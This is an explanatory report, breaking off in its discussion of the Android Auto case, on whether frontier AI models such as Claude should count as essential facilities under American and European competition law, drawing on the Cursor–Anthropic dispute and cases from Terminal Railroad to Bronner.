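# Should frontier AI models be treated as essential facilities under competition law?

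## What does it mean to call an AI model an essential facility?

In competition law, an essential facility is an input that a dominant firm controls and that its rivals need in order to compete but cannot reasonably duplicate. Railway terminals and telephone networks are the standard examples. If a court finds that something is an essential facility, it can order the owner to let rivals use it on reasonable terms. Some lawyers and policy researchers now ask whether this duty to give access should cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

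The market for coding assistants shows what such a duty would be for. Cursor is an application that helps programmers write software using AI models. Its maker at first bought access to these models from other companies, mainly Anthropic, which develops Claude. In January 2025 Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger said of Anthropic that his firm was "without a doubt their largest customer" (quoted in Schmalbach, *Did Anthropic Just Lose Its Biggest Customer?*, 2026). A month later Anthropic launched its own coding assistant, Claude Code. By early 2026, Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market and together held more than 70% of it, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026).

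Anthropic was now both Cursor's supplier and its competitor. It could raise the price of Claude, slow the service, withhold its newest model, or stop selling to Cursor altogether. Its commercial terms forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service", and Brookings reads that clause as broad enough to cover a coding application. Anthropic had also cut off Windsurf, a smaller coding firm, in 2025. Calling Claude an essential facility means claiming that Anthropic may not treat Cursor this way, and that the law should make it keep selling to Cursor.

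Cursor did find substitutes for Claude, but it is weak evidence that an independent application firm can manage without a supplier, because it ended up inside a company that makes frontier models. In January 2026 its chief executive told staff that the company needed its own model. Cursor then built one, Composer, on top of Kimi, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published for others to download, according to *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a history of the firm by the journalist Bao Yilong. In August 2026 SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion.

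### The freedom to refuse

American and European law both start from the rule that a business may choose its customers. In the *Colgate* case of 1919, the US Supreme Court affirmed a trader's right to exercise "his own independent discretion as to parties with whom he will deal". Lawyers call a decision not to supply a rival or customer a refusal to deal or, usually in Europe, a refusal to supply. A duty to deal is an exception to this rule, and the essential facilities doctrine is one basis for imposing it.

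The exception applies only to firms with a great deal of market power, which American law calls monopoly power and European law calls dominance. American courts typically look for a market share above 70% and almost never find monopoly power below 50%, as the antitrust lawyer John Taladay notes in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Essential Digital Facilities* (2023). *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* (Zapata Sevilla, 2024) ties dominance to a firm's ability to act independently of its competitors. It treats market share as only a proxy, with control of data and the capacity to degrade a service as further signs. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had 40% of business spending on access to models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. None of those shares would normally satisfy an American court, although a court might define the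 market more narrowly than Menlo Ventures did.

Competition lawyers also separate the market for an input (upstream) from the market for the products that firms make with it (downstream). Here models are upstream and applications such as Cursor are downstream. A firm active in both markets can harm its downstream rivals by denying them the input or offering it on worse terms, which lawyers call foreclosure. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* cites an older example, the government's accusation that the aluminium producer Alcoa bought more bauxite and water power than it needed so that competitors would go without. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a formal model of AI markets, treats discriminatory access terms as enough to shut rivals out, even if the supplier never sets a predatory price.

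It matters a good deal which of the two markets the excluded rival wants to compete in. In *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, the American law professor Erik Hovenkamp (2022) imagines a company that has built the only satellites able to bring fast internet to rural areas. If another firm wants to use those satellites to sell its own internet service, it is asking for a share of the monopoly that the investment created. Hovenkamp calls a refusal here a primary refusal, and he thinks courts should very rarely interfere with it, because a company that expects to have to share its satellites may never launch them. If the owner also sells internet telephone calls and blocks every other calling service from its network, that is a secondary refusal, which he thinks deserves much closer scrutiny than American courts now give it. An order to stop the blocking would leave the satellite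 monopoly intact and only keep it from spreading to telephone calls.

Cursor's position resembles that of the blocked calling service. A rival developer who demanded a copy of Claude to sell would resemble the second internet company. People often confuse these two claims when they talk about "access to AI".

The Supreme Court set out most of the reasons for courts' caution in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a case about sharing a local telephone network. Forced sharing may weaken the incentive to invest for both the owner and the rival, who can wait for a court order instead of building. A judge who orders a firm to sell must also set the price and other terms, and the Court thought judges were poorly suited to be "central planners". Competitors who have to negotiate with each other may also collude. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, which the Department withdrew in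 May 2009, went further and concluded that liability for simple refusals to deal should play no meaningful part in enforcement. It cited Judge Richard Posner, who objected to courts stepping in to "supply the missing regulatory regime" whenever Congress has left a natural monopoly unregulated.

Nikolas Guggenberger, writing in the same issue of the CPI Antitrust Chronicle as Taladay, disagrees. He thinks many of the objections rest on myths about the doctrine, such as the belief that a monopolist has nothing to gain from taking over a neighboring market. Hovenkamp's distinction offers a middle position, since the worry about investment is much stronger for a primary refusal than for a secondary one.

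"Essential" also has a narrower meaning in law than in ordinary speech. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* describes AI models as the essential infrastructure of the century and observes that nine in ten companies in one 2025 intake of the startup programme Y Combinator were built around AI. That is good evidence that application firms need some model, but the legal test is whether they need one particular firm's model. American courts require that control of the facility bring the power to eliminate competition downstream, so proof that it is highly useful is not enough. EU law similarly requires that the facility be indispensable, meaning that no actual or potential substitute exists.

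### Chips, cloud, models, applications

Researchers commonly describe the AI industry as a stack of four layers, each dependent on those beneath it. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, use ChatGPT as an example. ChatGPT is an application that runs on OpenAI's GPT models, which OpenAI trained largely on Nvidia's chips, in data centres belonging to Microsoft's cloud business.

Most of the large companies operate in more than one layer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, rent out computing power, offer models and sell applications. OpenAI and Anthropic buy their computing from these companies and have taken billions of dollars in investment from some of them. One firm can therefore be another's supplier, customer, shareholder and competitor at once. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that many applications may all depend on the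 same cloud, chip or model. The number of applications is therefore a poor guide to how much competition there is.

Someone could bring an essential-facility claim at any layer. This report asks whether the developer of a frontier model should have to supply it, which is a question about the model layer. The lower layers still matter because they limit what a model developer can deliver. Unlike a bridge, a model can be copied at almost no cost, but answering each request takes computing power. Schmalbach reports that in January 2025 Anthropic did not have enough chips to handle all of Cursor's traffic. An order to serve every applicant would have run into the same shortage, and a court would have had to decide which applicants had to wait.

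### Four kinds of access

A demand for access to a model can mean at least four things, and the legal and safety arguments are different for each.

The most ordinary kind of access is through an application programming interface (API), on the developer's public terms. The model stays on servers the developer controls. The customer's software sends a request, receives the output and pays by the token, a short fragment of text. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The developer can monitor, limit or end this use. This is the easiest kind of access for a court to order because a price already exists. Some participants in the U.S. Department of Justice's hearings proposed using the terms on which a firm sells to others as the benchmark for what it must offer a rival.

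Even API access can blur Hovenkamp's distinction between the two markets, though. In a process called distillation, a customer trains a new model on an existing model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. This makes a buyer of the input a possible competitor upstream, and OpenAI and Google both forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models. A court or regulator imposing a duty to sell API access would therefore have to decide whether developers could keep that prohibition.

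Some customers want more than the public API. They may want reserved capacity, early versions, or the ability to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data to do a particular job better. Windsurf's default model was a version of Claude that it had fine-tuned. Large buyers often negotiate such terms individually. OpenAI writes in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it typically relies on custom contracts with partners of SpaceX's size, partly to make sure that the integration is safe at scale. A judge would find no standard price for these services and would have to specify which tools the developer must provide. Fine-tuning also changes how a model behaves, so the developer's safety tests on the original model don't establish that the fine-tuned version is safe.

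A third demand concerns models that the developer does not sell generally because they are unfinished, reserved for its own staff, or supplied only to a few chosen partners. OpenAI's notice to SpaceX about Cursor's contract, given on 28 August 2026, proposed to end supply of existing models on 12 November and ruled out supplying future ones, including Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. A firm that wants such a model usually cannot point to a price or to past dealings. Before he joined the Supreme Court, Stephen Breyer asked how a judge can find a fair price for a monopolist's product when no other supplier's price is available for comparison. If nobody can buy the model, the judge lacks even the monopolist's own price. The developer may also have held the model back because of what it can do, in which case an order to sell would replace the developer's judgement of the danger with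 the court's.

The most far-reaching demand is for the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without its developer. A developer can close an API account, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. Some companies, including Meta with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen, choose to publish their weights. Refusal is seldom an issue with these open-weight models, although Ramzanali and Rajan warn that a company could use licence terms, such as those Meta sets for Llama's heaviest users, to favour some customers over others. Forcing the developer of a closed model to hand over its weights would give the recipient everything it needs, apart from computing power, to sell the same product. Refusing to hand them over is almost exactly Hovenkamp's primary refusal, so the case for intervention is weak. This kind of access also leaves the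 developer with the least control if the recipient turns out to be careless or malicious.

### Other duties to share

An essential-facility duty binds one firm, after a court or authority has found that the firm has market power and wrongly refused to supply a particular input. Several other proposals for AI sound similar but work differently.

A common-carrier duty requires every firm in an industry, such as railways or telephone service, to serve anyone who asks on reasonable terms, whether or not the firm is dominant. The idea is much older than competition law; English courts have held innkeepers to a comparable duty since at least the fourteenth century.

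A neutrality rule requires a provider to treat similar customers alike, including its own applications. The version that Ramzanali and Rajan propose would apply to model providers that offer an API to outsiders, without first requiring proof of monopoly power. The EU's Digital Markets Act also sets obligations in advance for large platforms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, but its list of covered services did not include general-purpose AI models when Zapata Sevilla wrote in 2024. Europe also has rules on switching between cloud providers, but *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) explains that they only protect customers who choose to leave a provider, so they would not have helped Cursor against OpenAI.

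A compulsory licence lets someone use a patent, a copyright or other intellectual property against the owner's wishes, usually for a fee. A licence alone would do little for a rival of a closed-model developer, because the rival does not have the model's weights. A court would also have to order the developer to hand them over.

Under public ownership, the state would be the supplier and decide whom to serve, so somebody would still have to write an access rule. Governments can also pay for shared computing facilities without owning a frontier model. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* recommends such facilities for universities, small firms, regulators and civil-society researchers, provided the operators allocate time on them transparently.

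## How did American courts build the doctrine and then narrow it?

Judges built the essential facilities doctrine case by case from two sections of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition statute. Section 1 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and section 2 forbids firms from monopolizing a market or attempting to. The Act contains no rule about sharing facilities. In each of the two oldest cases, the defendant was a group of competitors who together controlled something outsiders needed, rather than a single dominant firm.

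### Facilities that competitors owned together

Twenty-four railway lines met at St. Louis in the early twentieth century. None ran through the city, and about half stopped on the far bank of the Mississippi. For a time, a railroad could get its cars across by ferry or by either of two bridges, each with its own connecting tracks. In 1889, the financier Jay Gould and several railroads set up a company that came to own the ferry and both bridges. By the time the government sued, fourteen railroads owned the company, and any one of them could veto the admission of another railroad.

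In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the railroads that owned the crossings pointed out that they charged other railroads the same as they paid themselves. They blamed geography for the lack of alternatives, saying no single railroad could afford its own crossing. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that one unified system could serve a city better than several. But it objected that outsiders had no right to use this one and no say in running it, and that they had had a choice of crossings until the owners bought up the alternatives.

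The government asked the Court to dissolve the company. Instead, the Court gave the owners ninety days to submit a plan under which any railroad, existing or future, could become a joint owner on equal terms. The plan also had to let railroads that chose not to join use the crossings at about the same cost. The company would be dissolved only if the parties failed to agree on such a plan.

A generation later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945) went further, because it involved an input that outsiders could manage without. The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that pooled their reporting and agreed not to sell news to anyone else. A newspaper could join easily if it competed with no existing member. If it did compete with a member and that member objected, it had to win a majority vote and pay a fee, which for a new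 morning paper in New York came to more than $1.4 million. The defendants argued that other news agencies existed, so AP's reports were not indispensable. The Court replied that an indispensability test would make the Sherman Act "a dead letter", and held it was enough that the members had combined to put their competitors at a disadvantage. AP could still choose its members, but it could no longer count competition with an existing member against an applicant.

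Plaintiffs still cite both cases against single firms, usually without success. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) (*Trinko*), Justice Antonin Scalia explained that the law treats joint control more strictly because an agreement among competitors threatens competition more than one firm's decision does and is easier to remedy. A court can order the group to admit the outsider on the members' own terms, without having to work out a price. A single AI developer that refuses to sell its model therefore gets the more lenient rule. Developers who agreed on whom to refuse could not count on that rule, and an excluded rival might win without showing that their models were indispensable.

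### One firm acting alone

In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a duty to deal to a single company, an electric utility that sold power to consumers in 465 of the 510 towns in its part of Minnesota and the Dakotas. Each town generally had room for only one distribution system, which Otter Tail ran under a franchise lasting ten to twenty years. When the franchises in Elbow Lake and Hankinson expired, residents voted to set up municipal systems. Otter Tail refused to sell these towns power at wholesale or to transmit ("wheel") power that other suppliers were willing to sell them. Elbow Lake built its own generating plant, while Hankinson gave up its plan and renewed the franchise.

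The Court held, by four votes to three, that Otter Tail had used its monopoly power to shut out competition. The company had argued that antitrust courts should not intervene because the Federal Power Commission could already order utilities to connect. Both the majority and the dissent relied on the fact that Congress had considered making every utility carry power for anyone who reasonably asked, then dropped the idea. Justice William Douglas, writing for the majority, concluded that Congress had left the matter to private bargaining, where the antitrust laws apply. Justice Potter Stewart, in dissent, concluded that Congress had not wanted utilities to have such an obligation, and he thought the Commission was better equipped than a court to decide individual cases. The same disagreement would arise over AI models if Congress considered an access rule and rejected it.

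In *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983), the Seventh Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, set out the test that American courts still use. MCI had built microwave towers to carry business telephone calls between cities, starting with Chicago and St. Louis. To reach customers at either end, it needed local wires that belonged to AT&T's Bell companies. AT&T provided some connections but refused those for services that used its local switching machines.

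In December 1973 a judge ordered AT&T to make the disputed connections. An appeals court lifted that order in April 1974, and the next day AT&T told its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers on 24 hours' notice. A week later the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered AT&T to provide the connections after all. A jury eventually awarded MCI $600 million, which the law tripled to $1.8 billion. The Seventh Circuit upheld the finding that AT&T had unlawfully refused the connections, but it overturned some of the jury's other findings and ordered a new trial on damages. It held that a plaintiff must prove four elements:

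1. Control of the essential facility by a monopolist. AT&T had complete control of the local network.
2. A competitor's inability practically or reasonably to duplicate the facility. MCI would have had to lay millions of miles of cable to individual homes and businesses, and regulators would not have allowed it.
3. Denial of the use of the facility to a competitor. AT&T admitted that it had refused the connections.
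4. Feasibility of providing the facility. MCI had shown that the connections were technically and economically practical, and AT&T had no legitimate business or technical reason for refusing them.

The fourth element gives a defendant some grounds for refusing access. The court cited an earlier case to illustrate that the owners of a market building may turn away an applicant for lack of space or because the applicant is financially unsound. An AI developer short of computing power could make a similar argument.

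AT&T also claimed to have believed in good faith that regulators had not authorized MCI's services and that connecting them would be against the public interest. The court accepted that such a belief could excuse a refusal if it had a reasonable basis in regulatory policy and in concrete concerns. But the jury did not believe AT&T, whose own documents included references to "buying time" through "delaying tactics". A developer that refused access on safety grounds could expect its internal messages to be searched for similar evidence.

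Two years after *MCI*, the Supreme Court ruled against another monopolist without relying on the essential facilities doctrine. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), one company owned three of the four ski areas at a Colorado resort and a rival owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket to all four. The larger company demanded a growing share of the proceeds and then cancelled the ticket. To recreate it, the rival in effect offered to buy the larger company's lift tickets at full retail price, but the larger company refused.

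The Court upheld a jury verdict for the smaller company. The larger one had ended a presumably profitable arrangement and then turned down sales at its own price. The jury could infer that it was giving up short-term profit to weaken a competitor, which lawyers call a profit sacrifice. Profit sacrifice is a different kind of proof from the four *MCI* elements, which concern how badly a rival needs the input and how easily the owner could supply it.

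Lower courts drew on both *Aspen Skiing* and *Terminal Railroad* in developing the doctrine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and Federal Trade Commission as Amici Curiae*. The brief describes a duty that sometimes requires a monopolist active in two related markets to share an input from one of them.

### What *Trinko* changed

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon to lease parts of its New York telephone network to competitors. In late 1999, competitors complained that many of their orders were going unfilled. Federal and state regulators investigated, and Verizon ultimately owed $3 million to the U.S. Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. The day after the federal settlement, a law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T, one of those competitors, brought a class action. The firm claimed that Verizon's poor service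 to rivals had also violated the Sherman Act.

The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the claim. It noted that it had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need to recognize or repudiate it now. It added that the plaintiff would lose even under the doctrine, which serves no purpose where rivals already have access, because Congress had given them access by statute.

Regulation also weakened the plaintiff's case because the FCC and New York's utility commission had already fined Verizon and imposed reporting requirements, so an antitrust case would have added little. It could also have done harm, since disputes over individual orders were technical and very numerous, and a court that wrongly condemned ordinary delays might discourage legitimate business. The Court added that the case for antitrust enforcement is stronger in an industry where no regulator protects competition.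 AI is currently such an industry, since no American agency sets the terms on which developers must supply their competitors. If Congress adopted a neutrality rule for models and gave an agency the power to enforce it, *Trinko* would weaken essential-facility claims.

The Court also distinguished Verizon's conduct from the two earlier refusals by single firms. The ski company had refused to sell a rival the lift tickets it sold to everyone else, and Otter Tail had refused some customers a transmission service that it provided to others. Verizon had never offered the parts of its network to the public. They existed, in Scalia's phrase, "only deep within the bowels of Verizon", and the company had to build new systems to make them available. It had also never leased them voluntarily, so its reluctance was not evidence that it was willing to sacrifice profit.

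Under this distinction, access to an AI model through a public API resembles a lift ticket, while the weights of a closed model, or a model that only the developer's staff can use, are much closer to Verizon's internal equipment. A rival that demanded either would be asking a court to create a new product and a new market.

In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) the Court rejected an indirect way around *Trinko*. Internet providers that leased lines from a telephone company complained that it charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own internet service cheaply, which left them too little margin to survive. The Court held that this was not a separate offence. The providers had to prove either that the company had an antitrust duty to supply them or that its retail prices were predatory, meaning below cost with a real prospect of recovering the losses later. The maker of an independent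 coding assistant would have to prove one of the same two things if a model's developer charged it a high price for the model and undercut it.

By then, plaintiffs had little law to rely on. Shulman (2010), in *Refusals to Deal*, wrote that this area of law had once put "rather stringent limits" on monopolists and asked whether any of it was left.

Plaintiffs still have some room to bring claims when a refusal comes with conditions. The U.S. Department of Justice confined its chapter on refusals to "unilateral, unconditional" ones, in which a firm will never sell to a rival or will sell only at a price the rival considers too high. Courts have been much readier to act when a monopolist uses the threat of refusal to control what its customers do elsewhere. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), the Supreme Court condemned an Ohio newspaper that refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised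 on a local radio station. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build a competing product is at least arguably a condition, although a court might treat it as ordinary protection of Anthropic's investment. An application firm would probably do better to attack that clause than to claim a general right to be supplied.

### Critics and defenders

Much of the reasoning in *Trinko* came from Phillip Areeda, a Harvard law professor who had published *Essential Facilities: An Epithet in Need of Limiting Principles* in 1989. Areeda complained that judges were using the phrase "essential facility" as a conclusion, without explaining when the owner of an asset should have to share it or what the drawbacks of sharing would be. He thought courts should force sharing only in very exceptional cases, where it would substantially improve competition in the market as a whole, for example by lowering prices,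 and where the owner had no legitimate business reason to refuse. He also thought a court should not impose a duty it could not explain and supervise. The Supreme Court quoted this principle and wrote that Areeda "got it exactly right".

Areeda's co-author Herbert Hovenkamp carried the criticism further. Their treatise, which American judges often cite, calls for courts to abandon the doctrine. One of their objections is that consumers may gain nothing from the sharing if the court lets the monopolist charge its usual monopoly price for access, while a court that sets a lower price becomes a regulator. Public API prices ease this problem but don't solve it, because a developer under a duty to sell could raise the public price.

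Robert Pitofsky, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 1995 to 2001, and two co-authors defended the doctrine, arguing that it follows from a long line of Supreme Court decisions and that lower courts have kept it for extraordinary cases in which a firm uses its control of a bottleneck to eliminate actual or potential competitors. The second argument is stronger, because the four *MCI* elements are demanding and plaintiffs rarely satisfy them all. Their claim about precedent is weaker, because the railway and newspaper cases involved agreements among competitors and *Otter Tail* was decided by a single vote.

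The law professors Brett Frischmann and Spencer Weber Waller offer a more ambitious defence of the doctrine, treating essential facilities as a kind of infrastructure. Many people can use a road or a communications network at once, and most of its value comes from what they do with it. An owner that admits users only when doing so is profitable ignores the benefits to everyone else, so society gets less use out of the resource than it could. A general-purpose AI model fits this description fairly well, except that each request consumes computing power. But the argument is about the value of open access in general. It could equally support public funding or a neutrality rule, and it does not show that rivals need any one company's model.

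Nikolas Guggenberger has called on courts to revive the doctrine for dominant digital platforms. One attraction of his approach is that a court could compare a platform's treatment of outsiders with its treatment of its own services, instead of having to invent terms. But the plaintiff in *Trinko* asked for this kind of order, under which competitors would get terms as favourable as Verizon's own, and the Court still thought that enforcing it would require day-to-day supervision.

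### *AliveCor v. Apple*

The Ninth Circuit's *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2026) shows how a court now handles a claim about digital inputs. In 2017 the medical-technology company AliveCor released SmartRhythm, a feature that used heart-rate readings from the Apple Watch to detect atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. The readings came from an algorithm Apple had written to track exercise. In September 2018 Apple switched to a new algorithm, which was more accurate during exercise, and began sharing only the first moments of data from the old one. SmartRhythm no longer worked reliably, and AliveCor discontinued it in 2019. Apple had launched its own feature for detecting irregular heart rhythms around the time of the switch.

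AliveCor sued with evidence that Apple had recognized in internal discussions that changes to the old algorithm could harm competitors' features. Apple did not dispute on appeal that it had monopoly power in heart-rhythm apps for the Apple Watch. The trial judge nevertheless ruled for Apple, reasoning that a genuine product improvement is lawful even if it hurts competitors.

The Ninth Circuit reached the same result on January 8, 2026, for different reasons. It assumed that Apple could have improved its watch and kept sharing the old data, and it classified the decision not to share as a refusal to deal. AliveCor therefore needed an exception to the general rule. Because AliveCor did not rely on *Aspen Skiing*, the only exception left was the essential facilities doctrine. The court applied essentially the four *MCI* elements and added that the facility must be unavailable from any other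 source.

AliveCor's claim failed because Apple's own feature did not use the old data. It used a different set of readings, which Apple shared with outside developers. The court reasoned that the old data could not be essential to competition if Apple could compete without it. AliveCor objected that a product built on the shared readings would be worse than Apple's. The court answered that the doctrine requires access on equal terms but does not entitle a rival to whatever input would let it build the best product.

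An AI developer could rely on this reasoning directly if it sold outsiders the same model it uses in its own application, but not if it kept its best model for itself. The Ninth Circuit quoted the Areeda and Hovenkamp treatise, which describes an essential-facility claim as one against a monopolist that supplies itself with an input far superior to anything others can get. An application firm that could show a developer was doing this would have the evidence AliveCor lacked, but it would still have to prove that the developer had monopoly power and that it could not compete using another developer's model.

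Another passage in the opinion is less encouraging for such firms. AliveCor competed with Apple only in apps, so its complaint looked like what Erik Hovenkamp calls a secondary refusal. But the court cited Hovenkamp against AliveCor. He writes that the concern about free-riding returns when a competitor is in effect "asking the defendant to help it build a product" that it cannot build alone. A model developer could make the same argument against a coding assistant that depends on its model.

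Courts still disagree about whether essential facilities is a separate exception. The Ninth Circuit treats it as one, so a plaintiff there can win without proving that the monopolist sacrificed profit. The Supreme Court has accepted only the *Aspen Skiing* exception, and the Tenth Circuit built its analysis in *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013) around the sacrifice of short-term profit. Under that approach, a plaintiff has to show that the monopolist ended a voluntary and presumably profitable relationship with it. A start-up that no frontier developer has ever supplied cannot show this. It would have a better chance in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

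## When does European law make a dominant firm grant access?

The U.S. Supreme Court has neither recognized nor rejected the essential facilities doctrine. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has upheld orders to supply competitors since the 1970s, although it rarely uses the term "essential facilities". It relies on Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids dominant firms from abusing their position. The European Commission enforces the article and can fine firms that break it, and national authorities and courts apply it too. A national court that is unsure what the article means can refer the question to the Court of Justice and then apply the answer to the case.

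The strictest conditions for a duty to supply come from *Bronner*, a 1998 dispute over newspaper delivery. Since 2021 the Court of Justice has required claimants to meet them in fewer cases. Whether an AI developer must grant access therefore depends a good deal on whether *Bronner* applies to the particular refusal.

### Television listings and newspaper delivery

In the 1980s, viewers in Ireland and Northern Ireland who wanted a full week's television listings had to buy several magazines, because each broadcaster published only its own schedule. When Magill brought out a weekly guide to all the channels, the broadcasters sued it for copyright infringement and won injunctions. The Commission ordered them to license their listings, and the Court of Justice upheld the order in *Magill* (1995).

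Even a dominant firm may normally refuse to license its copyright. In *Magill*, the Court found exceptional circumstances because nobody could produce a general television guide without the broadcasters' listings, and the refusal to license them kept a new product from consumers who were likely to want it. The refusal also had no objective justification and was likely to exclude all competition in the market for television guides.

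Three years later, the publisher Oscar Bronner tried to extend this reasoning from copyright to a delivery service. The European Court of Justice's *Bronner* (1998) records that the company's newspaper, *Der Standard*, had 3.6% of daily circulation in Austria. Mediaprint had 46.8% and ran the country's only nationwide service for delivering papers to subscribers' homes in the early morning. Bronner offered to pay to join the service, arguing that the post arrived too late in the morning and that *Der Standard* had too few subscribers to run its own. Mediaprint replied that it had invested heavily in the service and had no duty to subsidize a competitor.

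The Court sided with Mediaprint. To win, Bronner would have had to show that the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner in the daily newspaper market, that Mediaprint could not objectively justify the refusal, and that home delivery was indispensable to Bronner's business because it had no actual or potential substitute. Publishers already used the post, shops and kiosks, which the Court counted as substitutes even if they were less advantageous for some papers.

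A potential substitute would have been a second delivery service. The Court saw no technical, legal or economic obstacle that made it impossible, or even unreasonably difficult, for another publisher to create one, alone or with partners. Bronner's small circulation did not count as such an obstacle. Bronner had to show "at the very least" that a second service would be unviable for newspapers with a circulation comparable to that of the papers Mediaprint delivered, which was about thirteen times its own.

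To prove indispensability under *Bronner*, an AI start-up would have to show that even a company with as many customers as the existing developer could not train and sell a comparable frontier model at a profit. Showing that the start-up itself lacked the money to train one would not be enough. American courts applying the four *MCI* elements ask whether a competitor could practically or reasonably duplicate the facility, which leaves more room to consider the competitor's actual circumstances.

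### The new product condition

Claimants face an additional condition when the input is intellectual property. In *IMS Health* (2004), a company sold drug manufacturers reports on German medicine sales, using a map that divided the country into 1,860 areas. The manufacturers had helped design the map and were used to it. A competitor, NDC, found that the manufacturers did not want data arranged differently, so it began using a similar map. A German court stopped it on copyright grounds.

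The Court of Justice held that a refusal to license could be abusive if it met the conditions on indispensability, competition and justification, and also prevented the appearance of a new product for which there was potential consumer demand. An applicant that essentially wanted to duplicate what the copyright owner already sold would fail. The Court also held that the owner need not have sold the input to anyone before, because it is enough to identify a potential or hypothetical market for it.

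A developer could not defeat a European claim for access to an unreleased model just because it had never put the model on sale. But if model weights count as intellectual property, a rival that wanted a closed model's weights to sell a similar chatbot would probably fail the new product condition. A firm that needed the model to build an application the developer did not offer would have a better argument.

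*Microsoft* (2007) loosened several of these conditions. Microsoft had refused to give Sun Microsystems, which made server software, the technical information it needed to make its servers work smoothly with Windows in office networks. In 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to disclose the information to competitors, which it took years to do. The General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions before any appeal to the Court of Justice, upheld this part of the decision.

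Microsoft pointed out that competing servers were still on sale. The court replied that the test was whether the refusal threatened all *effective* competition, which a competitor surviving only in a few niches does not provide. The court also accepted that a refusal could harm consumers by limiting technical development, so the Commission did not have to identify a particular new product that Microsoft had blocked. The court assumed without deciding that patents, copyright or trade secrets covered the information, and therefore applied the stricter conditions. A court asked to order the transfer of a model's weights could make the same assumption.

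Part of what Microsoft had to hand over did not yet exist in usable form, so its engineers had to write specifications that outsiders could follow. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) cite *Microsoft* for the principle that a duty to supply can cover an input even if the owner must first do some work to make it accessible. In *Trinko*, by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court counted Verizon's need to build new systems before competitors could use its network in the company's favour. In Europe, an AI developer could not justify refusing access to a model it used internally solely on the ground that it had never built an API for it.

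### Supply on bad terms

Bronner had asked for access and been refused. Other claimants already have access, or a legal right to it, and complain about the terms. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the Slovak regulator had required the former state telephone company to let competitors use the wires running to customers' homes. The company published an offer, but the Commission fined it after finding that it had withheld information about the network and set unfair conditions. The company argued that the Commission should have proved the wires were indispensable.

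The Court of Justice held that Slovak Telekom could not rely on *Bronner*, because that case protects a firm's freedom to choose whom it deals with, and the regulator had already required Slovak Telekom to give access. It added that *Bronner* also does not protect a firm that gives access on unfair terms, since an authority can correct the terms without forcing the firm to deal with anyone new. In *Trinko*, which had similar facts, the U.S. Supreme Court treated the statutory duty to give access as a reason not to apply antitrust law, whereas in Europe such a duty makes a competition claim easier to prove.

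EU law also treats a margin squeeze, the pricing tactic at issue in *linkLine*, as an abuse in its own right. A coding firm could therefore bring a claim in the EU against a dominant developer that American law would not allow.

Google also argued that *Bronner* applied when the Commission fined it €2.42 billion for displaying its own price-comparison service in prominent boxes with pictures, while its algorithms pushed competing services down the search results. Google said its competitors were really demanding access to the boxes, so the Commission had to prove that the boxes were indispensable. In *Google Shopping*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) rejected this argument because competing services already had access to Google's search results, and the complaint was that Google treated them worse than its own service.

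The judgment does not create a general rule against dominant firms favouring their own products, and the European Commission states that no such rule exists. An authority must still show that the favouritism departs from normal competition and can exclude competitors. However, a dominant model developer that gave its own application faster responses than its customers' applications would have difficulty claiming the protection of *Bronner* by calling this a refusal to supply.

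### Android Auto and platforms built for others

The Court went further in *Alphabet v. AGCM* (2025), known as *Android Auto*, which involved an outright refusal. Android Auto displays smartphone apps on a car's screen. The energy group Enel, which managed more than 60% of Italy's charging points for electric cars, had an app called JuicePass for finding chargers and paying for electricity. In September 2018, Enel asked Google to make JuicePass work with Android Auto (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Google supplied developers of media, messaging and navigation apps with templates, which are ready-made designs that let an app run safely on a car screen. It had no template for charging apps and refused to create one, citing security and the engineering resources required.

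According to SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking's refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025), the Italian competition authority, the AGCM, fined Google more than €102 million. Google appealed, and Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, referred the case to the CJEU. Google would very likely have won under the *Bronner* conditions, because JuicePass worked on Android phones without Android Auto, so drivers had a substitute, even if it was less convenient.

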